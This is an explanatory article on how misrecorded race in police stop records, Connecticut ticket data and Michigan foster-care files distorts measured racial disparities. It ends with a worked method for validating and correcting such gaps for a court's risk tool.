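The test would be inconclusive even if the records were correct. Suppose a trooper searches anyone with at least a 20% chance of carrying contraband. Of the white drivers searched, half have a 20% chance and half a 50% chance. Of the Hispanic drivers searched, half have a 20% chance and half a 40% chance. The hit rates are again 35% for white drivers and 30% for Hispanic drivers, although the trooper applied the same standard to everyone.

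### Relabelled searches in Texas

In November 2015, the Austin television station KXAN reported that Texas state troopers were recording many Hispanic drivers as white. Its journalists had reviewed more than 16 million records from five years of traffic stops. According to KXAN reporter Collister in *Finding Errors in Texas Data*, troopers had recorded about 1.6 million drivers with Hispanic surnames as white, including thousands with home addresses in Mexico. The station also obtained about 150 citations and 50 dashboard-camera videos, which confirmed that the errors did not come from later data entry.

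Luh (2022), in *Not so black and white*, tested whether some troopers recorded Hispanic drivers as white to hide bias. In her model, a trooper searches a driver when the chance of finding contraband is above a threshold. A biased trooper sets a lower threshold for Hispanic drivers, so searches of them fail more often. The state published searches and resulting arrests by race every year, which gave such a trooper a reason to record some failed Hispanic searches as white. Relabelling a successful search would be riskier, because the case might go to court, where someone else would read the file. Honest mistakes should be equally common in failed and successful searches, so Luh treats a higher rate of wrong labels among failed searches as evidence of bias.

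Luh used names and addresses to estimate the race of drivers searched from 2010 to November 2015. She counted a driver as Hispanic if the trooper had done so, or if more than 90% of people with the driver's surname were Hispanic and the driver lived either in a ZIP code that was more than 75% Hispanic or in a Spanish-speaking country. The trooper's entry disagreed with her estimate in about 26% of the roughly 49,000 searches of drivers she counted as Hispanic. After adjusting for county, time and type of vehicle, she found that disagreement was 2.3 percentage points more common when the search had failed. She found no significant difference for Black or Asian drivers.

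The 2.3-point difference suggests that the errors depended on the outcome, but it accounts for less than a tenth of the mislabelled failed searches. Troopers also mislabelled about a quarter of the successful searches, which the motive in Luh's model cannot explain.

Statewide, the errors made the gap in hit rates look smaller but did not reverse it. With recorded race, the hit rate was 27.7% for Hispanic drivers and 38.1% for white drivers, a gap of 10.4 points. With estimated race, the rates were 24.7% and 40.2%, a gap of 15.5 points. An auditor who used the troopers' entries would have found the right direction but missed about a third of the gap.

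The distortion was larger for some troopers. Luh split the troopers into four equal groups by how much more often they mislabelled failed Hispanic searches than successful ones. The recorded Hispanic hit rate was about 6 percentage points below the white rate in the group with almost no difference, but only half a point below in the group with the largest difference. A supervisor relying on the hit-rate test would have seen almost nothing wrong with the troopers in that last group.

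That result is partly built into the method, because relabelling failed searches raises the recorded hit rate whatever the trooper's motive. The estimates for individual troopers are also very imprecise, since most conducted few searches. A quarter of the troopers mislabelled successful searches more often than failed ones, by 29 points on average, though under the model they have no reason to do so. Luh attributes much of the spread in the estimates to estimation error. Troopers who scored higher on her measure were more likely to have a complaint against them, which gives the measure some outside support, but only 334 of the 1,873 complaints identified the trooper.

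### Innocent explanations and a changed rule

Steven McCraw, the director of the Texas Department of Public Safety, first blamed the troopers' in-car computer system. He then told lawmakers that troopers took drivers' race from licences and national databases, which often listed Hispanic people as white, according to the Texas Tribune (2015). Some troopers may also have seen "Hispanic" as an ethnicity and "white" as a race, although state law required them to treat the two as separate categories.

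These explanations could account for most of the mislabelling, but they do not explain why it was more common after failed searches. One possible innocent reason is that successful searches often lead to arrests, so the trooper spends longer with the driver and completes more paperwork, which could make the race entry more accurate. Luh points out that other people may read the file in a successful case, but that fits this explanation as well as it fits deliberate relabelling.

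Luh's earlier draft, *Not So Black and White* (2019), used a different method and produced different figures. It covered only male drivers from Texas, accepted surnames with a 75% chance of being Hispanic, and used data only up to May 2015. It classed 24% of 130,240 searches as "masked", meaning that the trooper had recorded the wrong race. Failed searches of Hispanic drivers were 3.3 percentage points more likely to be masked than successful ones. Both versions linked mislabelling to failed searches, but the draft concluded that Hispanic troopers were the most biased, whereas the 2022 version found them less biased than white troopers.

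After the KXAN report, McCraw ordered troopers to ask drivers their race. Luh treats this as the rule from then on, but Collister reports that McCraw withdrew the order a month later. Under the rule that replaced it, troopers record the race they perceive, and drivers can confirm it or object when they sign the citation. The later improvement in the records therefore can't be credited only to asking drivers. Public scrutiny and the audits the department promised may also have helped.

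The share of drivers ticketed as white who had Hispanic surnames fell from as much as 18% in the four years before the investigation to 4% in 2016, according to KXAN (2017). Luh's paper describes these percentages as the white share of all stopped drivers, but in her data that share was 69% before the change.

Under the new rule, the recorded Hispanic hit rate also fell by about 10 percentage points, relative to the comparison group, among the troopers who had relabelled failed searches most. When Luh used estimated race for the earlier period, the fall was only 3.5 points and was not statistically significant. Most of the recorded fall therefore seems to have come from the change in labels, not from a change in whom these troopers searched. She could not estimate race the same way for both periods because the public data for later years left out drivers' names.

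### One driver, two recorded races

A false entry is hard to detect when researchers have only one record for each person. Gera and Pierson tested for bias using police stop records from Arizona, Colorado and Texas in which a driver's recorded race changed between stops. Their test did not require knowing anyone's true race. It covered 157,755 stops of 54,170 drivers whom officers had recorded as white at one stop and Hispanic at another.

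They compared each driver with himself or herself:

chance of a search = driver's own baseline + effect of circumstances + δ × (1 if recorded as Hispanic, 0 if recorded as white)

The baseline accounts for everything about the driver that stays the same between stops, and δ is the extra chance of a search when the officer records that driver as Hispanic. Gera and Pierson's estimate of δ is the 0.4-point difference in search rates, with a 95% interval of 0.3 to 0.5. Arrests, which only Arizona and Colorado recorded, were also 0.4 points more likely when the driver was recorded as Hispanic, with an interval of 0.2 to 0.6.

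An innocent explanation would have to involve something that changes between stops and affects both the search and the recorded race. For example, officers in some counties might search more often and also be more likely to see drivers as Hispanic. The estimates stayed similar when the researchers adjusted for county, date, time of day and the individual officer. A search also gives an officer longer to look at the driver, which could affect the race recorded. In Arizona, the only state that recorded how long stops lasted, a difference of 0.6 points remained after the researchers adjusted for duration.

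The model assumes that an officer perceives a driver's race before deciding whether to search, but this order is not certain. If the officer settles on a race only after the search, the search may have influenced the recorded race. Gera and Pierson think this is less likely because people judge race very quickly, and they argue that associating searches with Hispanic people would itself be a worrying bias.

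The method also depends on the records showing the race that officers perceived. Gera and Pierson confirmed with all three patrols that they did, although McCraw had described a different practice in Texas in 2015. If officers deliberately recorded drivers they saw as Hispanic as white, the practice Luh studied, the estimate would be too low because searches of those drivers would be counted as searches of white drivers. Gera and Pierson excluded periods when earlier research suggested that this had happened.

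Their evidence is therefore fairly strong on the direction of the bias. The estimated size, 0.4 points, applies only to drivers whom officers recorded sometimes as Hispanic and sometimes as white, about 1% of drivers in the data. Officers may treat drivers whom everyone sees as Hispanic differently from these drivers, so the figure is not an estimate of the whole Hispanic–white gap in searches.

### False and missing tickets in Connecticut

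Some records describe stops that may never have happened. Connecticut State Police send information about traffic stops to a racial profiling database, while the state courts separately process every ticket. In June 2023, analysts at the University of Connecticut reported that the two sets of records for 2014 to 2021 did not match. They had "a high level of confidence" that troopers had falsified at least 25,966 ticket records in the profiling database, according to Connecticut Public (2023). Newsday reported that more than 58,000 stops may never have happened.

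The audit followed a news report that four troopers had invented hundreds of tickets to make themselves look more productive. The analysts identified 130 troopers with significant discrepancies. They also found real tickets that were in the court system but missing from the profiling database.

A mismatch between databases doesn't show why the record is wrong. The analysts acknowledged that they had not investigated whether troopers falsified the records deliberately or made careless mistakes. In February 2024, an outside review commissioned by Governor Ned Lamont attributed the problem to poor data entry and training rather than intentional falsification (Connecticut Public, 2024). It also criticised the state police for failing to respond effectively when they learned in 2018 that some troopers had falsified stops. By the time of the review, the police had cleared nearly 90 of the 130 troopers.

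An accidental false record distorts a measured disparity as much as a deliberate one with the same contents, but the cause affects how the errors are likely to be distributed. A trooper who invents a ticket has to choose a race for a driver who does not exist, and may choose the one least likely to attract attention. Clerical mistakes are more likely to resemble the trooper's real tickets. To obtain the right rates, an analyst must identify and remove the false tickets and also restore the missing ones.

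The State of Connecticut's *Governor Lamont Commissions Independent Review of Falsified Reporting of Traffic Records* (2023) reports that the number of errors fell every year, although some troopers still had many discrepancies in 2021. A trend in the recorded racial mix of drivers could therefore partly reflect a drop in false tickets.

### Unreported stops in Chicago

Illinois requires police to complete a form for every traffic stop, recording the driver's details, the reason for the stop and any search. Chicago officers also radio a dispatcher when they pull someone over. *Chicago Police Promised to 'Fix' Secret Traffic Stops* (Sabino, 2026) compared the dispatch logs with the forms and found that officers had failed to report more than half of their stops over the previous year. The same comparison two years earlier had shown that about a third were missing. The department introduced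 an electronic form in February 2026, but it has not led to a lasting improvement.

The missing forms make the decline in traffic stops look larger than it was. WTTW News' *CPD Failed to Document 267K Traffic Stops in 2025* reports 224,846 documented stops in 2025, 24% fewer than in 2024. Undocumented stops rose by 27%, from 210,622 to about 267,000, so total stops fell by only about 3%.

The logs contain almost no information about what happened during an undocumented stop, so they cannot replace the missing race data. Suppose that, in the documented stops, police stop Black drivers at seven times the white rate, similar to the ratio that Jalopnik's *Chicago Police Covered Up 200,000 Traffic Stops To Dodge Court-Ordered Reforms* gives for Chicago. Suppose also that the two groups are the same size and that officers document 46 of every 100 stops, as they did in 2025. Then about 40 of the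 46 documented stops involve Black drivers.

If the other 54 have the same racial mix, the true ratio is also 7. If half of them involve Black drivers, it is about 2. Black drivers would have the lower stop rate only if they accounted for fewer than about 10 of the 54. The records therefore support the conclusion that police stop Black drivers at a higher rate, but they leave the size of the difference much less certain.

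The racial mix may well differ between documented and undocumented stops. The city's police oversight agency found that officers who stopped Dexter Reed, a driver police killed in an exchange of gunfire in 2024, had failed to document several earlier stops that led to complaints. The reported search rate will be too low if officers tend to leave out searches they could not justify, and too high if they tend to leave out stops in which nothing happened.

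### When the records change along with the policy

Correcting race records can make police behaviour appear to change when it hasn't. Suppose that each year a patrol stops 1,000 Hispanic drivers and 1,000 white drivers, and searches 50 of the Hispanic drivers and 30 of the white drivers. The true gap in search rates is 2 percentage points every year, but the measured gap depends on the errors in the race records.

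| State of the records | Hispanic search rate | White search rate | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete and correct | 5.0% | 3.0% | 2.0 points |
| 20 failed Hispanic searches recorded as white | 3.1% | 4.9% | −1.8 points |
| 200 invented white tickets, with no searches | 5.0% | 2.5% | 2.5 points |
| All searches, but only half of the other stops | 9.5% | 5.8% | 3.7 points |

If the patrol corrects the records of relabelled searches, a new gap of 2 points against Hispanic drivers seems to appear. If it removes the invented tickets, the gap seems to shrink by a fifth. If officers begin reporting every stop, the gap seems to fall by almost half. In these examples, only relabelling affects the hit-rate test, because neither the invented tickets nor the missing stops involved searches.

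Now suppose the patrol also adopts a stricter search policy, which lowers the true Hispanic search rate from 5% to 4% and halves the true gap from 2 points to 1. If it corrects relabelled searches at the same time, the measured gap rises from −1.8 points to 1, and the patrol might abandon a policy that worked. If it instead replaces incomplete forms with complete ones, the measured gap falls from 3.7 points to 1, and the policy appears to have achieved more than twice its true reduction.

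Texas troopers recorded 17% of the drivers they stopped as Hispanic in 2012, before the KXAN investigation, and 43% in 2016, after it, according to the Texas Department of Public Safety's *2012 Traffic Stop Data Report* and *2016 Traffic Stop Data Report*. Dividing the stops by the census population in each report gives a white stop rate 3.2 times the Hispanic rate in 2012, and a Hispanic rate 9% higher than the white rate in 2016. The department had also changed its race categories in November 2015, removing "other" and adding "Middle Eastern".

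Part of the shift may have been real. An earlier Texas Tribune analysis (2015) found that the recorded Hispanic share of tickets had already risen from 10.5% in 2009 to 21.8% in 2014. The department began sending troopers from across the state to the Mexican border in 2014, which could have increased the number of Hispanic drivers they stopped. McCraw, however, attributed part of the earlier rise to better recording after a 2009 law change. The published totals do not show whether troopers began stopping Hispanic drivers more often or only began recording them correctly.

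## Racial misclassification in foster care decisions

Michigan's child protection agency investigates reports of abuse and neglect, and can place children in foster care. As with police stops, the officials who make these decisions can also change the race recorded in the file. *Unwarranted Disparity in High-Stakes Decisions* (Baron, Doyle and colleagues, 2024) compared the agency's race codes with school records, in which families had reported the children's race. It estimated how often the two disagreed and how much the agency's codes understated the racial gap in foster care placements.

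### Comparing children at the same risk

A case begins with a call to a state hotline. A screener talks to the caller for about 15 minutes and decides whether to open an investigation. Screeners open one for about 60% of calls. An investigator then has up to 30 days to investigate and recommend whether to remove the child from home. Supervisors and judges rarely disagree with the recommendation. About 3% of investigations lead to removal, and these children spend an average of 17 months in foster care.

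Under agency policy, investigators should remove a child only if the child faces an imminent risk of harm at home. A gap in removal rates could therefore reflect a difference in risk. Baron, Doyle and colleagues (2023), in *Discrimination in Multi-Phase Systems*, the study that the school-records work extends, measured the unwarranted disparity, which is the difference in removal rates between Black and white children with the same risk of future maltreatment. They counted children as at risk if the agency would investigate them again within six months of leaving them at home. The overall figure is a weighted average:

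gap among at-risk children = removal rate of at-risk Black children − removal rate of at-risk white children

unwarranted disparity = (gap among at-risk children × share of children at risk) + (gap among other children × share not at risk)

This measure includes indirect discrimination. If investigators remove poor children more readily than better-off children at the same risk, and Black children are more likely to be poor, the resulting racial gap is unwarranted even if no investigator considers race. Grossman (2024) notes that researchers have proposed several other statistical measures of disparate impact.

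### Outcomes that nobody observes

Once an investigator removes a child, nobody can observe what would have happened to that child at home. These invented figures for one county show the problem.

| | Black children | White children |
|---|---|---|
| Investigated | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Removed | 40 | 30 |
| Left at home, investigated again | 144 | 170 |
| Left at home, not investigated again | 816 | 800 |

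To calculate the gap among at-risk children, the county needs to know how many of the 40 Black children and 30 white children it removed were at risk. It could learn this if one investigator received a random share of cases and never removed anyone, because those children's later outcomes would show the risk in the whole population.

No investigator leaves every child at home, but many in Michigan remove very few children. Most cases go to the next investigator in the local team's rotation, so investigators on the same team receive similar mixes of cases. Baron and colleagues therefore compared each investigator's removal rate with the share of children left at home whom the agency investigated again. They fitted a line to these points and extended it to a removal rate of zero.

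Suppose that 15% of the Black children left at home are re-investigated for investigators who remove 4% of Black children, and 15.5% for investigators who remove 2%. A straight line through these two points reaches 16% at zero removals, so 160 of the county's 1,000 Black children were at risk. Of these, 144 stayed at home, so the other 16 were removed, and the removal rate for at-risk Black children is 16 ÷ 160, or 10%. If the same method finds that 180 white children were at risk and 10 of them were removed, the white rate is 10 ÷ 180, or 5.6%. The gap is 4.4 percentage points among at-risk children and 0.4 points among other children, and the overall unwarranted disparity is 1.1 points.

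A small error in the line can greatly change the gap among at-risk children. If the line for Black children reached 16.5% instead of 16%, the county would conclude that it had removed 21 of 165 at-risk Black children, and the gap would be 7.2 points. The overall disparity would still be 1.1 points, because the county would count five more removals among at-risk Black children and five fewer among other Black children.

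Across 244,576 investigations in Michigan, Baron and colleagues estimated an overall unwarranted disparity of 1.7 percentage points, with a standard error (the typical size of the chance error) of 0.2. This was larger than the raw gap of 1.2 points because white children were at higher risk but had a lower removal rate. Among at-risk children, investigators removed 13.4% of Black children and 7.6% of white children, a gap of 5.8 points with a standard error of 2.3. The gap among other children was 0.8 points and was not statistically significant.

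### What the design assumes

The comparison is fair only if investigators with low removal rates receive the same kinds of cases as other investigators. Baron and colleagues excluded sexual abuse cases, which tend to go to experienced investigators, and repeat reports, which often go to the previous investigator. Among the remaining cases in the same ZIP code and year, children's characteristics did not predict whether their investigator had a high removal rate.

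The design also assumes that investigators affect a child's later risk only by removing the child. But investigators can also refer parents to services such as parenting classes, and in 6.8% of investigations they did so without removing the child. Few parents seem to take up these services, and in one common programme only 5% to 10% did. Baron and colleagues calculated that take-up would have to be about 60% before the services could explain all of the overall disparity.

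Bounds can replace the fitted line. The risk in each group is lowest if none of the removed children were at risk and highest if all of them were. Across all combinations of these risks, the overall disparity was between about 1.2 and 2.1 points. The range is narrow because removals are rare. Baron, Doyle and colleagues (2024) applied similar bounds to most US states in *Unwarranted Racial Disparity in U.S. Foster Care Placement* and found that the disparity fell between 2008 and 2020. This trend is reliable only if agencies recorded race consistently.

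A new investigation is an imperfect sign of maltreatment, much as an arrest is an imperfect sign of crime. Detroit Free Press' *Pilot projects will help stop the overreporting of children of color* (2024) describes projects in Detroit and Ann Arbor responding to concerns that medical staff are more likely to report injuries as abuse when the child is Black. Such overreporting would make Black children's measured risk too high, which Baron and colleagues argue would make their disparity estimate too low. They found similar disparities when they used confirmed maltreatment instead of new investigations, and when they separated calls by professionals with a legal duty to report from calls by relatives, neighbours and others.

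### Families' answers and the agency's codes

For the school-records study, Baron and colleagues matched investigations from 2008 to 2017 to public school files by name, date of birth and sex. About 96% matched, giving a sample of 220,832 investigations of 178,372 children. The school data come from a form that a parent or guardian completes when a child first enrols. The researchers counted a child as Black or white only if the family chose no other category.

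The agency keeps one race code per child. The code may come from an earlier investigation or from a state benefits database in which families report their own race, and investigators can change it at any time. The researchers could see only the final code, so they could not tell who had entered it or whether an investigator had changed it.

Baron and colleagues' February 2024 draft reports that the agency misclassified about 9% of white children and 11% of Black children. The November 2024 version, which later became a book chapter, gives a range of 8–9%. The later figures match the case counts in the February draft, which are 9,993 of 128,576 investigations of white children (8%) and 4,631 of 51,013 investigations of Black children (9%).

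The draft also shows which codes the misclassified children received.

| Agency's code | Share of white children | Share of Black children |
|---|---|---|
| Multiracial | 2.4% | 5.2% |
| Hispanic, Asian, Native American or missing | 5.2% | 4.0% |
| Black (for white children) or white (for Black children) | 0.6% | 1.5% |

The agency rarely recorded Black children as white or white children as Black. The earlier study had excluded 48,523 investigations of children whom the agency coded as neither Black nor white, so it left out most misclassified children instead of counting them in the wrong group.

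Excluding children from the sample has a different effect from mixing two groups. If the excluded Black and white children had the same removal rates as other children of the same race and risk, the sample would be smaller but the estimated gap would be right on average. The estimate is biased when the gap among the excluded children differs from the gap among those who remain in the sample.

Comparing totals would not have revealed the errors. In both sources, 59% of the children were classed as white and 23% as Black, because the agency also coded some children from other groups as white or Black. According to their families, about a tenth of the children the agency recorded as white, and about a tenth of those it recorded as Black, belonged to a different category.

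The data do not fit the simple account that investigators hid biased removals by coding high-risk Black children as multiracial, much as some Texas troopers appear to have relabelled failed searches. Among Black children left at home, the agency re-investigated 13.8% of those misclassified and 14.3% of those coded correctly. For white children left at home, the rates were 14.4% and 17.5%.

Baron and colleagues do not treat families' answers as the only true measure of race. In *The Social and Statistical Construction of Race*, Adukia, Hornbeck and colleagues (2025) found that self-reported race varies with income and education among people with light brown skin. The choice of categories also matters. The national foster care study counts a child as Black if the agency recorded the child as Black, alone or with another race, whereas the Michigan study leaves multiracial children out of both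 groups.

### How much of the gap the codes hid

To find out how much the missing children mattered, Baron and colleagues split the gap among at-risk children into two parts:

total gap ≈ (gap among correctly coded children × their share) + (gap among children coded as multiracial or other × their share)

Each share is the fraction of at-risk Black children with that kind of code. If the shares differ for white children, there is a small remainder. As before, the researchers estimated each removal rate by extending a line to investigators who remove nobody.

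| Gap among at-risk children | Estimate | Standard error | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total, using families' answers | 8.3 points | 3.7 | 1 to 16 |
| Part visible in the agency's codes | 6.2 points | 3.6 | −1 to 13 |
| Part hidden by misclassification | 2.0 points | 0.8 | 0.4 to 3.6 |

An analyst who used the agency's codes and dropped the children who were not correctly coded would measure a gap of nearly 7 points, about a sixth below the total. The hidden part is larger, about 24% of the total, because the 6.2 points are the gap among correctly coded children multiplied by their share, roughly 0.9, and the analyst would not multiply by that share. This calculation leaves out children from other groups whom the agency coded as Black or white, although they would also affect the analyst's figure.

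The 2.0-point estimate may be too high. Investigators removed misclassified Black children in about 150 cases. At the earlier study's rate of 15.5%, about 7,900 of the 51,013 investigations of Black children would have involved an at-risk child. Even if all 150 removed children were at risk, and investigators removed no at-risk white children whom the agency had misclassified, the hidden part would be 150 ÷ 7,900, or 1.9 points. The published estimate can exceed this ceiling because it weights investigators' results by their total caseloads instead of counting every Black child equally. But the ceiling assumes the most extreme case, so the hidden part seems likely to be smaller for the average Black child.

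The school records gave the researchers a better measure of race, but their estimate of the total gap is still imprecise. Most of the uncertainty comes from estimating how many of the removed children were at risk, which is just as hard when every race code is right. The evidence is reasonably good that at-risk Black children were removed at a higher rate than at-risk white children, but the gap could be 2 points or 15. The estimate that the race codes hid 24% of the gap is uncertain for the same reason. If they hid 2.0 points, that is 43% of the gap when the total is one standard error lower, at 4.6 points, and 17% when it is one standard error higher.

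### Setting a threshold from the gap

Baron and colleagues also asked how an algorithm could eliminate the disparity. They trained a model to predict whether the agency would investigate a child again. Its inputs were the type of allegation, the family's history with the agency, and the child's age, sex and county. The model would recommend removal for any child whose predicted risk was above a threshold, which could differ by race.

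Thresholds of 24.2% for Black children and 29.9% for white children would keep each group's overall removal rate at its current level. The model would then recommend removing about 7% of at-risk Black children and 3% of at-risk white children. Lowering the threshold for white children to 28.6% would raise the removal rate for at-risk white children to about 7% and close the gap at the investigation stage.

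That would still leave a gap across all hotline calls, because screeners open investigations for 63.3% of calls about at-risk Black children and 59.5% of calls about at-risk white children. To offset this, the removal rate among the white children investigated has to be higher than the Black rate:

required white rate = 7% × 63.3% ÷ 59.5% ≈ 7.5%

The white threshold would have to fall further, to 28.0%, to reach that rate. If the screening gap were twice as large, the required rate would be about 7.9%, and the threshold would have to be even lower. From a directional finding, the agency would know to lower the white threshold relative to the Black one, but not how far, and lowering it too far would reverse the disparity.

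Even this study does not settle the right thresholds. The February draft lowers the white threshold by 1.3 percentage points to close the gap at investigation and by another 0.6 points to offset screening. Baron and colleagues gave reductions of 5.7 and 2.3 points in slides for a conference the following month, without explaining the change. The draft's thresholds also rely on the agency's race codes, so they do not correct for the misclassification the study found.

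### Objections to separate thresholds

Under this policy, two children with the same predicted risk could receive different recommendations because of their race, which would raise constitutional objections. Baron and colleagues support their measure by citing the disparate-impact standard under Title VI, the civil rights law that covers federally funded programmes. Federal support for that standard has since weakened, as shown by the Justice Department's December 2025 rule and an April 2025 executive order listed in The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights' *Disparate Impact in AI Accountability Sources*.

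A lower threshold would also separate more white families whose children would have been safe at home, because the agency cannot tell in advance which children are at risk. Baron and colleagues argue that removing more at-risk white children would probably help them, since earlier research in Michigan found that foster care improved schooling and reduced later crime among children in borderline cases. They have less evidence about children who are not at risk and draw no firm conclusion about the policy's overall effect on welfare. They estimate that if the agency instead closed the gap by removing fewer Black children, the gap between Black and white adult conviction rates would grow by about 10%.

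The model would also miss many at-risk children whom investigators now remove. With the same number of removals, it would recommend removing about 7% of at-risk Black children, while the earlier study estimated that investigators removed 13.4%. The 13.4% estimate is imprecise, but the comparison suggests the model would narrow the racial gap partly by being worse than investigators at identifying children in danger.

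Some officials have tried to hide race from decision-makers instead. In 2021, Los Angeles County supervisors voted to test "blind removals", in which staff decide on foster care without knowing the child's race. The Los Angeles Times opinion piece *Reducing Racial Disparities in Foster Care Might Endanger Black Children* (2024) warns that efforts to narrow the gap could leave Black children in dangerous homes. Hiding race would not remove a disparity that arises from poverty or other traits correlated with race. It also would not offset the gap from call screening, because doing so requires treating the two groups differently at the later stage.

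The threshold calculations assume that the agency follows every recommendation. In practice, an investigator would probably make the final decision, and the disparity in decisions people make with an algorithm's help can differ from the disparity in its predictions. *On the Fairness of Machine-Assisted Human Decisions* (Gillis, McLaughlin and Spiess, 2021) studies this situation with a formal model and a laboratory experiment. The policy has thresholds only for Black and white children, so Michigan would also have to decide which threshold applies to a child whom the family calls Black and the agency codes as multiracial.

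## What a study of misreported race would need

The Michigan study could check the agency's race codes because families had already reported their children's race to schools. A court without a second record like this would have to get a better measure of race for a sample of its defendants.

Suppose the county court wants to know how much more often a risk tool wrongly flags Black defendants than white ones. Among people in its file who were not rearrested, the tool flagged 29% of the 4,000 recorded as Black and 23% of the 4,000 recorded as white. The measured gap in false positive rates is therefore 6 percentage points, with a standard error of about 1 point. The court wants to use this measured gap to estimate the true one.

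### Drawing the validation sample

The court first has to choose the measure of race that fits its question, which here is self-reported race.

Staff should then draw people at random from the court's own file, for the same years as the decisions under study, because volunteers may differ from everyone else. *Integrating Misclassified EHR Outcomes with Validated Outcomes from a Non-probability Sample* (2025) notes that a standard correction for errors in medical records assumes a simple random validation sample, and uses other methods because its own sample was not random.

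The validation sample can include extra people from small groups. Nab, van Smeden and colleagues (2021), in *Sampling Strategies for Internal Validation Samples for Exposure Measurement–Error Correction*, simulated studies that use waist size as a stand-in for abdominal fat. Sampling separately within ranges of waist size was 31% more efficient on average than sampling at random from the whole study when the validation sample was a tenth of the main study, but only 10% more efficient when it was 40% of the main study.

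Mitani, Mercaldo and colleagues (2021), in *Survey design and analysis considerations when utilizing misclassified sampling strata*, studied a survey that chose patients partly by the race in their medical records and then asked them their race. At one Tennessee hospital, 94% of respondents recorded as Black reported being Black. The figure was 96% (54 of 56) among those who said they trusted the healthcare system and 87% (20 of 23) among those who did not. With so few respondents, this difference could be due to chance.

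Mitani and colleagues then simulated a population in which such differences were real. Surveying 500 people from each of five recorded groups, instead of 2,500 people at random, cut the typical chance error for Asian patients by about two-thirds. But the analyst had to weight each person by the number of patients they represented, because without weights, the 95% intervals for the Black–white difference contained the true value only 68% of the time.

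How the court draws the sample also determines which error rates it can calculate directly, as *Common misconceptions about validation studies* (2020) explains. If staff sample only people recorded as Black, they can calculate what share of those people are Black. To learn what share of all Black defendants the file records as Black, they must also sample people recorded as something else and weight the results.

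For each person in the sample, staff should note the recorded race, the self-reported race, the tool's flag, whether police rearrested the person, and which officer entered the race. They need the officer because one officer can make many of the errors. Suppose the court chose 24 officers at random and checked ten records from each. If errors by the same officer had a correlation of 0.1, the court would need 1.9 times as many records for the same precision as if it drew records at random from the whole file.

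### Multiracial people, blanks and failed matches

The federal standard for race questions, revised in 2024, lets people choose several answers to a single question and adds a Middle Eastern or North African category. Justice record systems generally allow only one entry, according to Finlay and colleagues. The court should keep every answer a person gives and report the gap under more than one grouping, such as "Black only" and "Black, alone or with another race". If it compares more than two groups, it needs a table showing what share of people of each self-reported race is recorded in each category, instead of a single attenuation factor.

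Staff should treat a blank race entry as another recorded category and sample from it too. People they cannot reach are a harder problem. Suppose the court samples 120 people from each recorded group and a fifth of each sample does not answer. Among those who answer, the recorded race is correct for 90% of people recorded as Black and 70% of those recorded as white. If everyone who did not answer were misrecorded, the purities would be 0.72 and 0.56. If none were, they would be 0.92 and 0.76. The attenuation factor could then be anywhere from 0.28 to 0.68, and the true gap from about 9 to 21 points. A few more phone calls or visits to the people who did not answer may help more than a larger initial sample.

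Matching the file to another database can also fail more often for some groups than for others. Suppose that, of 1,000 people recorded as white, 800 are white and 200 are Hispanic, and that the match succeeds for 90% of the white people but only 60% of the Hispanic people. The purity would then be 86% in the matched sample, compared with a true purity of 80%. Finlay and colleagues found such a difference among people who had been in prison and whose race they could establish. They had a usable census answer for 75% of the white people and 64% of the Black people. For the rest, they relied on Social Security data, which agreed closely with the final category for Black and white people but less well for other groups.

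The court can compare match rates by recorded race, flag, rearrest and type of surname. It should also try to contact a random sample of the unmatched people, because similar match rates across recorded groups can hide large differences between true groups.

### Correcting the gap

Suppose the court reaches everyone in its sample and finds purities of 0.9 for people recorded as Black and 0.7 for people recorded as white. The attenuation factor is 0.9 + 0.7 − 1, or 0.6. If the errors in recorded race are unrelated to the tool's flags among people of the same true race:

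corrected gap = measured gap ÷ factor = 6 ÷ 0.6 = 10 points

The standard error has to allow for chance error in both numbers:

(standard error of corrected gap)² ≈ (standard error of measured gap ÷ factor)² + (measured gap × standard error of factor ÷ factor²)²

If the factor's standard error is 0.05, the first term is (1 ÷ 0.6)², or 2.78, and the second is (6 × 0.05 ÷ 0.36)², or 0.69. They add up to 3.47, so the standard error is about 1.9 points and the 95% interval runs from about 6 to 14.

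Correcting the gap could change the court's decision. If the judges accept gaps of up to 5 points, the measured gap does not show a violation, because its lower 95% confidence bound is 4.4 points. The correction raises that bound to 6.9 points, which is enough to show one.

To get a standard error of 0.05 for the factor, the court needs about 120 validated records in each recorded group:

(standard error of factor)² = (0.9 × 0.1) ÷ 120 + (0.7 × 0.3) ÷ 120 = 0.0025

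The factor's standard error is the square root of 0.0025, or 0.05. With only 30 records in each group, it would double to 0.1, and the standard error of the corrected gap would rise to 2.4 points.

Adding more defendants to the main file cannot make up for a small validation sample. Even with an unlimited number of defendants, the 240 validated records would leave a standard error of about 0.8 points. *Decision-theoretic recruitment and validation planning for depression surveys* reports the same limit in a planned survey. The survey needed a margin of error of 2 percentage points, but with its validation data the margin could not fall below 2.9 points, however many people it invited. With 2,500 validated people without depression, the target was just achievable but required 83,583 invitations, compared with 15,705 if 5,000 were validated.

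*The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar correction to errors in a medical test. In its example, 5.3% of 225 pregnant women and girls tested positive for HIV. The corrected estimate was 2.4%, but its standard error was 3.7 percentage points, largely because the validation study included only 32 people known not to have HIV. When the standard error formulas do not apply, analysts can repeatedly resample both the main and validation data to see how much the corrected estimate varies.

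### Errors that depend on the flag

Dividing by 0.6 gives the wrong answer if errors in recorded race are related to the tool's flags. The court doesn't have to assume they are unrelated if it estimates the racial make-up of flagged and unflagged people separately. These invented results have the same overall purities as before, 0.9 and 0.7.

| Recorded race and flag | People in file | Share who are Black | Black people | White people |
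|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black, flagged | 1,160 | 95% | 1,100 | 60 |
| Black, not flagged | 2,840 | 88% | 2,500 | 340 |
| White, flagged | 920 | 50% | 460 | 460 |
| White, not flagged | 3,080 | 24% | 740 | 2,340 |

The tool flagged 1,560 of the 4,800 Black people (32.5%) and 520 of the 3,200 white people (16.25%), so the true gap is about 16 points. The simpler correction's estimate of 10 points is too low mainly because the tool flagged 38% of the Black people recorded as white and 31% of those recorded as Black.

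With this method, the court would need about 1,000 validated records instead of 240, or about 250 people in each row, to keep the standard error at about 1.9 points. Estimating the gap in false negative rates as well would require another sample, perhaps of similar size, of people who were rearrested. Separate estimates for three police departments would triple the total for both samples from about 2,000 to about 6,000.

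The main file is still useful because it reduces the number of people whose race the court must validate. If the court compared flag rates using only a random validated sample, it would need about 2,000 people, instead of 1,000, to estimate the false positive gap with the same precision.

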